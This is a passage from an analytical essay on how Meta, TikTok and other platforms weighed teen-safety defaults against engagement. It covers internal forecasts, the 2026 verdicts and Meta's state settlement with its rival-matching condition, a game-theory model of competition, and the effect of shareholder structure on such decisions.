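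The choice of five years probably matters as well, because a default for new accounts does not affect anyone who has already joined. If people join at 13 and count as teenagers until they turn 18, then after one year a fifth of teenage users will have joined under the new rule, and after five years all of them will have. In that simple model, a loss of 2.2% in the fifth year is 0.44% in the first, and a two-week test would show almost no loss.

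Such a test would also miss some of the damage to the network. Meta's staff worried about "friending losses", because private accounts are harder to find and follow. A teenager with fewer connections sees fewer posts and has less reason to come back. Friends who would have seen that teenager's posts also have less reason to return. An ordinary A/B test can't easily measure an effect that spreads from one group to the other. The forecast therefore depended on assumptions that outsiders cannot check, and the growth team had an interest in a high estimate.

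The private-account forecast of 2.2%, whether or not it was accurate, was large by Meta's standards, and an employee described it as "HUGE". Hiding like counts had reduced Instagram's daily users by only 0.09%, and Instagram had not made that the default either.

### Teen Accounts

On 17 September 2024 Instagram announced that it would move all teenagers into accounts that are private by default, with limits on who can message them and what they see. Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024) explains that teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen any of the built-in protections. By June 2025 Teen Accounts were available in every country where Instagram operates, and Meta had begun extending them to Facebook and Messenger.

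Mosseri told Good Morning America that the protections were meant to address parents' main concerns without requiring parents to do anything. Meta has since cited private accounts as one of many decisions that "could hurt engagement and growth". In January 2026 it wrote, "These restrictions may hurt our bottom line," and said it had adopted them because they were right, but it gave no estimate of the loss.

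The documents from 2020 support Meta's claim that it expected protective defaults to hurt growth, since its own growth team had forecast this. They count against its claim to have "consistently put teen safety ahead of growth for over a decade", because in 2020 it faced the same trade-off and chose growth.

It is less clear that Meta had a free choice in 2024. States had sued it the year before. In *Our statement in response to Meta's announcement to introduce teen accounts* (2024), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, welcomed the protections and said they followed its talks with Instagram. In the United States, critics in Congress and child-safety groups saw the launch as an attempt to slow new legislation, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. But no law required the full package, and Meta applied it worldwide. Teen Accounts are best described as a sacrifice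 Meta made under pressure, several years after its own staff first recommended the main part of the package.

There is little public data on the effects. Meta says that teenagers in the new accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram overnight, but it published no percentages with that claim. The 97% of younger teenagers who kept the restrictions needed a parent's permission to remove them, so the figure reflects that requirement as much as teenagers' acceptance of the restrictions. A figure for 16- and 17-year-olds would be more informative. The school districts' lawyers could not examine Meta's internal results because the deadline for collecting evidence had passed.

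A default also protects only the teenagers the company recognises as teenagers. The plaintiffs' brief cites an internal Meta estimate that at least 30–40% of teenagers had registered as adults. If 35% had done so and Meta's software corrected none of their ages, a default that 97% of recognised teenagers kept would protect only 63% of all teenagers. Meta uses software to find teenagers with adult accounts, so the share protected is probably higher.

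### Testing whether the protections work

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, tested Instagram's safety tools in March 2025 using accounts he had set up as if for a teenager. Fairplay, one of the campaign groups behind the resulting report, *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, says researchers at New York University and Northeastern University then worked with him in June and July to verify the results. They could test 47 of the 53 features. According to After Babel's *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, 64% of those 47, or about 30, were ineffective or no longer available.

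Daily Sabah reports that the testers drew their list from youth-safety announcements going back more than a decade, so the 64% covers many older tools and is not a failure rate for private accounts. It also gives a minor reminder the same weight as a block on strangers' messages. The report did not come from neutral parties either. Béjar later testified for the states, and parents who blame social media for their children's deaths founded two of the groups. Meta said that the report misrepresented its efforts, according to TribLive. But university researchers took part, which makes the results more credible than a campaign group's own test would be.

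The most relevant finding is that Instagram still encouraged the test accounts to follow adults they did not know. Instagram lets teenagers receive messages from people they follow, so those adults could then message any teenager who followed them. Private accounts stop strangers from approaching teenagers directly, but they offer little protection when Instagram suggests the stranger to the teenager. Changing those suggestions would be a separate decision that would also slow growth.

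### TikTok's 60-minute limit

TikTok's daily limit for minors shows that a default can also be too weak to change much. In March 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18. It was on by default, but users could easily get past it or turn it off. In TikTok's test, teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, or by 1.4%. A 60-minute limit that nobody could exceed would have cut the average by at least 45%.

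These figures come from a lawsuit Kentucky filed in October 2024. The state redacted TikTok's internal material so poorly that reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could copy and paste the hidden text (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024, *States probed TikTok for years*). A judge then sealed the complaint.

Kentucky alleges that TikTok chose three measures of success for the limit, none of which was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* adds that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the limit cut teenagers' use by more than 10%.

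A tenth of teenagers' time would have been about 11 minutes a day, seven times the fall that TikTok measured, so TikTok was nominally prepared to accept a considerable loss. But Kentucky also alleges that an executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved the feature only on condition that it had a minimal effect on TikTok's "core metrics". Both conditions could have applied if the core metrics covered users of all ages, since a large percentage fall among teenagers would be a much smaller percentage of the total.

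The school districts' lawyers add that TikTok rejected a limit that users could not bypass. They also quote a message with instructions for staff to release new parental controls by 23 March 2023, because the chief executive, Shou Chew, was due to testify to Congress that day. In response to the Kentucky disclosures, TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He pointed out that TikTok had introduced the default limit voluntarily, along with private accounts by default for users under 16.

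That is a fair defence against the charge that TikTok did nothing. But the company tested the limit, found that teenagers used the app almost as much as before and, according to Kentucky, did not try to make it more effective. The 60-minute limit was a voluntary protective default but not a sacrifice, because TikTok approved it expecting to lose very little.

### The verdicts and the price of delay

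In March 2026, juries in two states found against Meta on consecutive days. A New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube and Instagram compulsively as a child, with Meta responsible for 70% of the damages and Google for the rest. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the Los Angeles verdict as the first time a jury had treated social media apps as defective products. Both companies said they would appeal, and Meta argued that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

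The damages were small for Meta. In the third quarter of 2026, its advertising brought in enough revenue to cover its $4.2 million share of the Los Angeles damages in about nine minutes and the New Mexico damages in about 13 hours. However, the Los Angeles case was a test for about 2,000 others. If each ended with the same award, the total would be $12 billion.

A rough calculation shows how this changes the decision Meta faced in 2020. Suppose that 100 million teenagers used Instagram every day and that each brought in 19 cents a day, Meta's worldwide average in 2026. Losing 2.2% of them would cost Meta about $150 million a year, so the New Mexico damages alone would equal two and a half years of lost revenue. The number of teenagers is invented, and the calculation leaves out their later value to Meta as adults. The damages also covered much more than private accounts. Still, the revenue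 Meta protected by waiting was probably modest compared with what it now risks in court.

In 2020 the harm from waiting fell almost entirely on teenagers. The growth team's published estimates include lost users but not damages, although Meta's legal team was among those that recommended a launch. The company did not always treat the law as a firm limit. Jurors in Oakland saw an internal document with the line "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified that he did not remember whether he had written it. For a company that reasons this way, a larger expected penalty makes delay more expensive even if its concern for users stays the same.

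Liability may also discourage companies from measuring harm. The estimate of 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day helped the plaintiffs because Meta had measured the harm and then refused the remedy. A company that wants to avoid such evidence could adopt protections earlier, but it could also stop measuring. Volichenko testified that colleagues had told him his well-being team existed mainly to protect Meta in future lawsuits.

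The verdicts cannot have prompted Teen Accounts, which Meta had launched 18 months earlier, though the lawsuits already under way may have contributed. The litigation's influence is easier to see in the August 2026 settlement. Meta had warned that damages in the states' case could reach $1.4 trillion, according to Platformer, and in the settlement it accepted a default block on teenagers' use between midnight and 6 a.m., as described in Fortune's *You only get like two hours of alcohol* (2026). Three years earlier, Instagram's managers had refused even to silence younger teenagers' notifications at night by default.

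## What rivals do to the cost of restraint

The night block that Meta accepted in August 2026 will grow from six hours to nine only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under similar rules. When it announced the settlement, Meta (2026) gave as its reason that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another." If that is right, a platform that acts alone to protect its users loses some of them to rivals, and those who leave lose some of the protection. Many antitrust lawyers believe nearly the opposite, that firms treat users well only when those users could leave for a rival.

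### A model with two firms

Suppose two similar platforms are each considering a protective measure, such as a daily time limit. A platform that adopts it gains a benefit *B*, for instance from advertisers' trust or fewer lawsuits, but loses *O* hours of use that people give up altogether. If its rival does not adopt the measure, the platform also loses *S* hours to that rival. An hour of use is worth *m* to either platform.

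Compared with doing nothing, each firm earns *B* − *mO* if both adopt the measure. If only one does, it earns *B* − *m*(*O* + *S*) and its rival gains *mS*. The table shows one firm's payoff when *m* = 1, *O* = 10, *S* = 15 and *B* = 18.

| | Rival adopts | Rival holds out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm adopts | 8 | −7 |
| Firm holds out | 15 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns 7 more by holding out. Both firms therefore hold out and earn nothing, although each could have earned 8. This prisoner's dilemma arises whenever *B* is greater than *mO* but less than *m*(*O* + *S*).

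With these numbers, rivalry blocks only measures whose benefit is between 10 and 25, because even a firm with no rivals would refuse a measure below 10, and a firm with rivals would adopt one above 25 alone. The value of an hour matters as much as the number of hours. Facebook's viral videos earned little, so *m* was small, which helps explain how it could cut them in 2017 without waiting for YouTube.

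If the firms face the same choice every quarter, they may manage to cooperate without a contract. Suppose each keeps the measure for as long as the other does, and a payoff next quarter is worth *δ* times as much as one now. Keeping the measure is worth 8/(1 − *δ*), while dropping it earns 15 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping it is better if *δ* is at least 7/15, or about 0.47, which would be true of even a fairly impatient firm. But this only works if each firm can see what the other is doing, and a firm can see its rival's default time limit but not the weights in its ranking system. An explicit agreement between competitors could also break antitrust law, and it wouldn't bind a new rival.

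### When competition improves a product

The model assumes that users leave a platform that protects them, but some might prefer such a platform. If the measure attracted 5 hours from the rival, a firm that adopted it alone would earn 18 − 10 + 5 = 13, and the rival would lose 5 until it adopted the measure too. Competition would then encourage firms to adopt the measure.

Srinivasan (2019) made a historical case for this view in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*. She argued that Facebook won users from MySpace partly by promising more privacy. In her account, it began using its tracking of users across the web for advertising only after its main rivals had gone.

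The ruling in United States v. Google supports part of her argument. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He cited a 2020 study in which Google found that it would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. He treated this freedom to lower quality as a sign of monopoly power, much like the freedom to raise prices. The finding does not mean that Google made its results worse, and a short study could miss users who leave slowly, as Bing's did when Microsoft deliberately made it worse.

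A firm that can make its product worse without losing users could also make it less compulsive without losing them to a rival. In the model, a monopolist has an *S* of zero and adopts any measure with a benefit *B* above 10. But weak competition probably also reduces *B*, because users with no alternative can't reward a firm for treating them well.

Judge James Boasberg came to a different conclusion about Meta in November 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had argued that Meta held a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends and family, and that without rivals it had let the service get worse. Boasberg ruled that Meta did not hold a monopoly, because people now used Facebook and Instagram largely to watch videos from strangers, as they do on TikTok and YouTube. He relied partly on what people did when an app became unavailable, such as during TikTok's brief shutdown in the United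 States in January 2025, when many turned to Facebook and Instagram. The same evidence supports Meta's claim that it would lose teenagers if it restricted them and its rivals didn't.

Competition from TikTok led Facebook to turn to short video, which people watched in large quantities. But as Kleinberg and colleagues showed with a model, the time people spend on a platform is not enough to tell whether they are better off. Competition rewards whatever makes people open one app rather than another, so it does not reliably improve their welfare. It works well for search results, which people can judge in seconds, but less well for a limit on use that they would welcome on reflection and resent late at night.

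### Pinterest

Pinterest is the best-known platform to use well-being as a selling point. Bill Ready, its chief executive since 2022, has presented it as a more positive alternative to other social media. The company has also told advertisers that people trust brands more when they see them in positive surroundings. In 2023 it made the accounts of all users under 16 private, with no option to make them public.

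Pinterest kept growing, and in autumn 2025 it reported a record 600 million monthly users, more than half of them from Generation Z (born from the late 1990s to the early 2010s). This is evidence that a strict default for teenagers need not ruin a platform's appeal to young people. Nobody outside the company knows how much faster it would have grown without the restriction.

Pinterest's experience does not show that Instagram could have done the same without hurting its business. A person planning a kitchen does not need strangers to follow them, so a private account takes away little of what Pinterest offers. People also often come to Pinterest looking for something to buy, so even a short visit is valuable to advertisers. Pinterest still cares about visits, as its tests of app-icon badges showed.

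### Where the lost time goes

The phone records from the 2020 election study give a rough idea of how *S* compares with *O*. When people left Facebook, other apps gained about three times as much time as people gave up altogether. If *S* in the example above were 30 instead of 15, a firm would need a benefit of more than 40 to act alone, but still only 10 to act together with its rival.

That estimate of *S* is probably too high for a time limit. The people in the study were adults who left Facebook completely, and they spent some of the freed time on Meta's own Instagram or on apps that no agreement between social media companies would cover. A teenager who reaches a limit after two hours may also be more willing to put the phone down.

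Users can face a similar dilemma among themselves. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 US college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If everyone else stayed, the students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. But they would pay an average of $28 to have most students at their university, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. Many of them used the apps mainly because other people did.

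The students were judging a situation they had never experienced, so the exact sums may be unreliable. But the result suggests that *B* also depends on what rivals do. A limit is worth more to a teenager whose friends have the same limit, because that teenager misses less by logging off. Meta's limit provides part of this benefit because it covers every user Meta identifies as a teenager on its own apps, but their friends can still carry on without them on TikTok.

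### What Meta agreed to

Meta and the states signed their settlement in the second week of the trial in Oakland. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers received it and entered it as a court judgment on 26 August 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

By default, teenagers in the participating states will get two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, and only a parent can loosen the limit. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) lists several exceptions, including messaging and any single video or audio programme of at least 22 minutes. When a teenager reaches the limit, Meta must not suggest switching to an exempt activity. If Meta detects that a teenager has several accounts, those accounts share a single allowance.

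Meta will close both apps to teenagers from midnight to 6 a.m., except for messages and settings. It must hide like counts on teenagers' own posts and other people's, the change it declined to make a default after Project Daisy. It must also mute most notifications during school hours and interrupt long sessions with prompts to pause. Teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed, but the personalised one will remain the default.

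An independent auditor with access to Meta's data and staff will check compliance every year for five years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but that the auditor's recommendations are not binding. The states must apparently keep the full reports confidential. The public will see summaries, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*.

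Most of the terms last ten years. The two that restrict use most directly, the daily limit and the night block, last only five years unless Meta's rivals accept equivalent rules. Meta has six months to make many of the changes, so nobody can yet measure how much they will reduce use.

The settlement is evidence of what a company asks for when it has to restrain itself and its rivals don't. It doesn't count as a sacrifice, because Meta agreed to it in the middle of a trial.

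### The second phase

Meta's obligations become stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent rules. The daily limit then falls to one hour per app, while the limit across all Meta's apps stays at two hours, and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Both last for the full ten years. A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose half the daily allowance, but one who splits two hours equally between Instagram and Facebook would lose nothing.

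A rival can meet the condition by signing a binding commitment with the states, by coming under a law that imposes similar rules, or by adopting such rules voluntarily and passing an independent audit. From 25 January 2027, New York will bar large platforms from showing minors personalised feeds, or sending them night-time notifications about those feeds, without a parent's consent, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. This binds Meta and its rivals at the same time, but it sets no daily time limit, so it probably would not meet the condition by itself.

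The settlement also covers new rivals like TikTok. A new app joins the list of rivals if it competes for the same kind of use and, for four months in a row, has at least 5 million monthly teenage users in the United States and those users average at least 30 minutes a day on it. If the new app is not under equivalent rules, the second phase can end. The definition excludes games, messaging services and AI chatbots, so teenagers could move to any of these without affecting Meta's obligations.

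In a research letter in the Journal of the American Medical Association, Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University and her co-authors estimated how much difference the other platforms would make. They applied the two-hour limit and the other first-phase rules to past records of teenagers' app use (Spangler, 2026, *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*). Meta's apps accounted for 19.7% of the teenagers' time on the five main platforms.

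| Effect of the rule | Meta's apps only | All five platforms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teenagers who would reach the two-hour limit | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Use prevented on heavy-use days | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Users affected by the night block | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| Use prevented on those nights | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Late-night notifications blocked | 9 | 25 |
| School-hours notifications blocked | 14 | 37 |

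Hale called the estimates an "outer limit". They assume that Meta recognises every teenager, that no parent loosens the rules and that nobody switches to another app. If the 63.1% comes from adding up time on all five platforms, it also overstates what matching rules would achieve. The second phase would give each rival's app its own one-hour daily limit, so a teenager could still spend four or five hours a day on social media. The figures for the night block are easier to interpret, because every app would close at the same time.

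### Whether the condition gives rivals a reason to join

A fully conditional promise would solve the problem in the two-firm model. If one firm commits to adopt a measure only when its rival does, the rival gets 8 by adopting it and 0 by refusing, so it adopts. Meta's promise is only partly conditional, because Meta has to apply the first phase whatever happens. Its rivals can therefore refuse and get the 15.

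The five-year expiry reduces that temptation. Suppose the payoffs in the table are yearly, and Meta drops its limits after five years if the rival has not matched them. Over ten years the rival earns 5 × 15 = 75 by holding out and 10 × 8 = 80 by matching. If it values each year's earnings 5% less than the previous year's, holding out is worth slightly more, about 65 against 62. The real payoffs are unknown, but expiry after five years looks like a weak threat to a company that wants teenagers' time now.

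The settlement also makes it expensive for rivals to join. Meta owes the states about $5 billion more if its rivals adopt equivalent limits and those with annual profits of more than $10 billion owe comparable sums. That threshold excludes Snap, which is why Meta asks only YouTube and TikTok for money, although the second phase also depends on Snap. A law that imposed the same limits on everyone could trigger the second phase without the extra payment, because the limits alone would not make rivals owe money.

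The threat of state lawsuits probably matters more to Meta's rivals than anything Meta has promised. Gonzalez Rogers asked how likely the extra payments were, since the rivals were not parties to the case. Both sides answered that several states were already suing those companies or working on legislation. The $5 billion gives states another reason to continue, because any state that does not meet the payment condition within ten years permanently loses its share.

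Meta might gain from paying the extra instalments, which come to about $500 million a year, or 0.2% of its advertising revenue at the rate of late 2026. It would gain if matching limits brought back more than that in revenue from lost use, or kept teenagers who would otherwise leave for good. The stricter second phase would reduce the gain, and teenagers' share of Meta's revenue is not public.

### $17.1 billion or $18 billion

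The published totals differ because they cover different payments. The table uses PPC Land's sums of the amounts in the settlement's exhibits.

| Payment | Guaranteed | Depends on rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten instalments to 47 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories | $11.66 billion | $5.02 billion |
| Separate claims over Facebook users' data | $0.46 billion | none |
| States' legal and investigation costs | $0.08 billion | none |
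| Total | $12.19 billion | $5.02 billion |

The instalments come to $16.7 billion, the figure in Axios' *Meta agrees to $17 billion deal*. The data claims raise the total to $17.1 billion, of which $12.1 billion is guaranteed. Most states announced these two figures. Legal costs bring the total to $17.2 billion. Meta's figure of $18 billion also includes Texas, which settled separately for more than $1 billion. Florida and New Mexico did not join.

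Meta said in August that it expected to record a charge of about $10 billion for the agreement in the third quarter. The guaranteed payments total $12.2 billion over ten years, which is worth roughly $10 billion today at 5% interest. If Meta calculated the charge this way, it excluded the $5 billion that depends on rivals. Under US accounting rules, a company records such a loss once it considers the loss probable, so Meta may have been urging its rivals to join while regarding the extra payment as unlikely.

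In October, Meta told investors that its operating profit for the quarter had fallen by 37%, although revenue had risen by 26%. A charge of $10 billion would more than account for the fall, which was about $7.6 billion. These results don't show how the limits will affect use, because most of the limits had not started.

### The tobacco settlement

Several commentators compared the deal with the 1998 settlement between US states and the largest cigarette companies. Those companies also worried that firms outside the agreement would undercut them. Gioino (2026), in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, points out that the two agreements address this worry in opposite ways. The tobacco companies may pay less if they lose market share to firms that did not sign, whereas Meta pays more if its rivals accept the rules.

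The two deals affect the states in more similar ways than this contrast suggests. Under the tobacco settlement, a state could protect its payments by passing and enforcing a law that made manufacturers outside the settlement set money aside. In both cases, a state gains financially by binding the companies outside the deal. The main difference is that the reduction in tobacco payments depends on how much business the signatories lose, while Meta's payment depends on whether its rivals accept the rules, however many teenagers switch to those rivals in the meantime.

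The tobacco deal was also far larger, with more than $200 billion in payments to the states. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta settlement reaches the features not the engine* puts Meta's bill at about $1.7 billion a year, or ten days' profit. Meta's shares rose slightly after the announcement.

### What supporters and critics say

The most common criticism is that Meta is taking credit for measures it had to accept. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* accused the company of presenting "its game of prisoner's dilemma with YouTube and TikTok as moral leadership". The comparison to a prisoner's dilemma is accurate, but it also supports Meta's claim that an industry-wide rule would work better. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, told Bansal and Hendrix that she agreed with Meta on that point and asked "why it took a courtroom to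 get Meta there".

Other critics think the settlement leaves the most important features unchanged. The Knight-Georgetown Institute welcomed the default time limits but objected that teenagers or their parents must opt out of feeds built to hold attention. This objection is strong because few people use Instagram's optional tools. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, said the deal leaves out protections that his state had already won at trial, according to Fortune's *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026).

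Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, criticizes the matching condition as a company "paying state officials a bounty to impose specific rules on its competitors" and says she knows of no precedent. She argues that such settlements let states obtain rules that the First Amendment might not allow them to pass as laws, without giving users a chance to object. Texas Policy Research's *Meta Settlement Raises Texas Parental Rights Questions* warns that rules written around Meta could make it harder for smaller companies to compete. The threshold of 5 million teenagers reduces this risk for new apps, but an app that grows past it would face states seeking to apply rules that Meta helped write.

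The settlement also has supporters. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said the deal was imperfect but included many of the protections her organisation had campaigned for (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*).

### How the rivals responded

TikTok, YouTube and Snap had said nothing publicly by 28 August, two days after Meta's open letter urged TikTok and YouTube to join, Swift (2026) reported in *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US states' deal*.

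About a month after Meta settled, TikTok settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle with TikTok. Alabama had sued TikTok the year before, and the case was due to go to trial in September. *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) had described Meta's agreement as a "down payment" on change across the industry.

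Keller found that some of TikTok's promises repeat Meta's wording but that they are weak by comparison. TikTok also copied the idea of a conditional payment, but Meta pays states if rivals accept rules like Meta's, while TikTok pays Alabama if other states accept a settlement with TikTok. If those states accept similarly weak terms, they could satisfy TikTok's condition without satisfying Meta's, which requires "substantively equivalent" obligations.

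Bansal and Hendrix report that under Meta's settlement, if a rival gets more favourable terms from a state for comparable claims, Meta is entitled to the same treatment. The clause protects Meta from being the only company under strict rules, but it also means that a rival's negotiations could loosen Meta's rules. At the end of November, three months after Meta's appeal, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat were still outside the settlement.

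### China's limit on minors' gaming

China avoided the problem by restricting every games company at once. From 1 September 2021, its regulators allowed people under 18 to play online games only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. That is three hours in an ordinary week, compared with 14 on Meta's apps under the two-hour daily limit. Companies had to check players' identities through a national registration system, and the rule did not let parents grant more time.

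Tencent, the largest of the companies, reported that minors' share of the time spent playing its games in China fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later. Their share of the money spent on the games fell from 4.8% to 1.1%. In the model's terms, no law-abiding competitor could collect the *S*. The rule also cost Tencent relatively little, because minors had brought in less than 5% of its games income in China.

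Tencent could count only the minors it recognised, and a child playing on a parent's account would appear as an adult. An earlier Chinese limit gives further reason for caution. In 2019 regulators restricted minors to 90 minutes of play on most days and three hours on public holidays. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 7 billion hours of play from before and after that rule and found no fall in heavy play. The data did not show players' ages, so the much larger number of adults could have hidden a fall among minors. The 2021 rule was also much stricter and had tighter identity checks.

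## Investors, owners and staff incentives

A platform that gives up engagement for its users' sake also has to answer to its shareholders, who can sell, and to its employees, whose pay may depend on growth. In 2018 Facebook and Twitter both told investors that they had accepted losses to improve their services. Their share prices moved in different directions, mostly because of the companies' other announcements.

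### How share prices reacted

| Date in 2018 | News about use | Share price | Other news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 January | Facebook expects people to spend less time on it | −4.4% during trading | Little |
| 1 February | Facebook reports a 5% loss of time spent | +4%, a record high | Revenue up 47%, costs forecast to rise 45–60% |
| 9 July | Twitter confirms suspending about 70 million accounts | Almost −9% at midday | Little |
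| 27 July | Twitter reports 1 million fewer monthly users and forecasts a further fall | −20.5% | Profit forecast below expectations |

The fall in Facebook's share price on 12 January 2018 is the best evidence of what investors thought of a welfare change alone. Mark Zuckerberg had announced the feed overhaul the evening before. In *Facebook changes News Feed, investors click on 'sad'*, Randewich and Ingram (2018) put the loss of market value at $23 billion, more than Snap was worth. An analyst at Stifel stopped recommending the shares because he could not estimate the economic effect, but some hedge funds bought more.

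Less than three weeks later, Facebook reported that time spent had fallen. The shares dropped 4% that evening but recovered after Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, spoke to investors on a call, according to TheWrap's *What Dip?* Fox Business' *Facebook shares hit all-time high, despite user drop* reported that they reached a record the next day. The results were already public when the call began, so the recovery was probably due in large part to what executives said on it, including that the lost video time had earned little. The Motley Fool's transcript also includes a forecast of much higher spending and a one-time tax charge of about $2.3 billion. Investors therefore had other reasons to buy or sell, and the rise doesn't show that they approved of the lost time.

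### Twitter's removal of fake accounts

Twitter's shares fell on 9 July, before the company had published any results. Shen (2018) reported that the drop erased $3.1 billion in market value, as investors worried that its account suspensions would hurt Twitter's finances. But in its letter to shareholders later that month, Twitter (2018) explained that many of the accounts it removed had never counted as active users. It had caught some when they signed up, and others had been inactive for more than a month.

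In the letter, Twitter gave three reasons for the fall in monthly users from 336 million to 335 million. It had removed accounts and put the "health" of the platform first, it had decided not to pay phone companies in some countries to carry its service by text message, and, to a lesser extent, the EU's new privacy law had affected it. Together these had reduced monthly users by more than 3 million, but Twitter did not say how many each accounted for. It expected to lose several million more in the next quarter.

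Investors also had a financial reason to sell. Bloomberg's *Twitter Shares Plunge as Company Predicts Decline in Users* (2018) reported that Twitter forecast a quarterly operating profit, on its preferred measure, of at most $235 million, while analysts had expected $268 million. The shares had gained 79% that year, so even a modest disappointment could cause a large fall. Facebook's shares had dropped about 19% the day before, in what AFP's *Twitter shares plunge in black week for social media* (2018) described as a bad week for the whole industry. The 20.5% fall in Twitter's shares, reported in Fox Business' *Why Twitter, Inc. Stock Plunged 27% in July* (2018), therefore can't be treated as the cost to shareholders of removing fake accounts.

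Removing fake accounts may not be a sacrifice either. It lowers the user count, but advertisers don't want to reach automated accounts, which buy nothing. Brian Wieser of Pivotal Research told AFP that such purges improved Twitter's position with advertisers and regulators. Twitter's daily users had meanwhile grown by 11% in a year.

Twitter gave up more when it moved engineers from projects meant to attract users to work on platform health and compliance with the privacy law. It told shareholders that this would slow growth in the near term, though it expected to gain in the long term. In early experiments, its new tools reduced abuse reports from conversations by 8% and from search by 4%. Twitter promised to continue the work "regardless of the near-term impact on metrics", and it did so even after its shares fell.

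Besides selling their shares, shareholders can press for new management and faster growth. In early 2020 the investment firm Elliott Management bought a stake in Twitter and sought to replace its chief executive, Jack Dorsey. Dorsey stayed, but the agreement that ended the dispute came with a goal of increasing daily users by at least 20% that year. Nine months later Twitter dropped its retweet prompt, citing a fall in sharing as one of its reasons. Nothing on record connects the growth goal to that decision, but a company with such a goal is less free to keep a feature that slows its users down.

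### A founder with most of the votes

Elliott could not have threatened Zuckerberg in this way. Meta has two kinds of voting shares, Class A with one vote each and Class B with ten, and Zuckerberg holds most of the Class B shares. If a founder owns a fraction *f* of a company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one-vote shares, the founder's share of the votes is

10*f*/(1 + 9*f*).

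If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a 13% stake gives the founder about 60% of the votes, and any stake above one eleventh (9.1%) gives a majority. Zuckerberg's actual position is close to this, since he owns 13% of Meta and controls 61% of its votes (Gioino, 2026).

Such a founder still loses money when the shares fall. If the company's value drops by $23 billion, a founder with a 13% stake loses $3 billion on paper. But investors cannot replace the board or sell the company, so the founder can keep an unpopular policy for years. This control helped Zuckerberg accept that users spent less time on Facebook in 2017.

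It also means that nobody can hold the founder to the policy if he changes his mind. Zuckerberg decided how far to extend the change to reshares in 2020, led the return to video when TikTok became a threat, and brought political posts back in 2025. A former employee called this power "dictatorial", according to Fortune (2021), and Jennifer Grygiel of Syracuse University said that Zuckerberg had always put growth first. The 2017 cuts are an exception, but Grygiel is right that one person makes the decision.

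In October 2026 Meta moved to create a third class of shares, Class C, which will carry no votes and will help Zuckerberg keep this control (Meta, *Schedule 14C Information Statement*, 2026). Every shareholder will receive one Class C share for each share they own, under a new charter that takes effect on 19 January 2027. Companies belonging to Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had 56.1% of the votes and approved the plan in writing, so Meta held no shareholder meeting. A committee of independent directors had unanimously recommended the plan.

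Meta's stated reasons for its non-voting share plan include raising money and paying employees without diluting anyone's votes. It had also worried that Zuckerberg's voting power could fall to about 53% if he sold shares to pay a proposed California wealth tax (The Straits Times, 2026, *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*). But Gerut's *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (2026) reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by issuing shares before Zuckerberg lost his majority. Some shareholders have sued to block the plan, accusing him of being "fixated with his control" (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*).

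The new shares could reduce how much a founder has to lose. If Zuckerberg sold all his Class C shares, and they were worth as much as the others, his stake in the company would fall from 13% to 6.5% while his votes stayed the same. A $23 billion fall in Meta's value would then cost him $1.5 billion instead of $3 billion. An agreement with the company restricts such sales, so this is the largest effect that the shares he receives in January could have. With a smaller stake, he would lose less money if Meta gave up profit for users' welfare, or for anything else, including a race to build AI.

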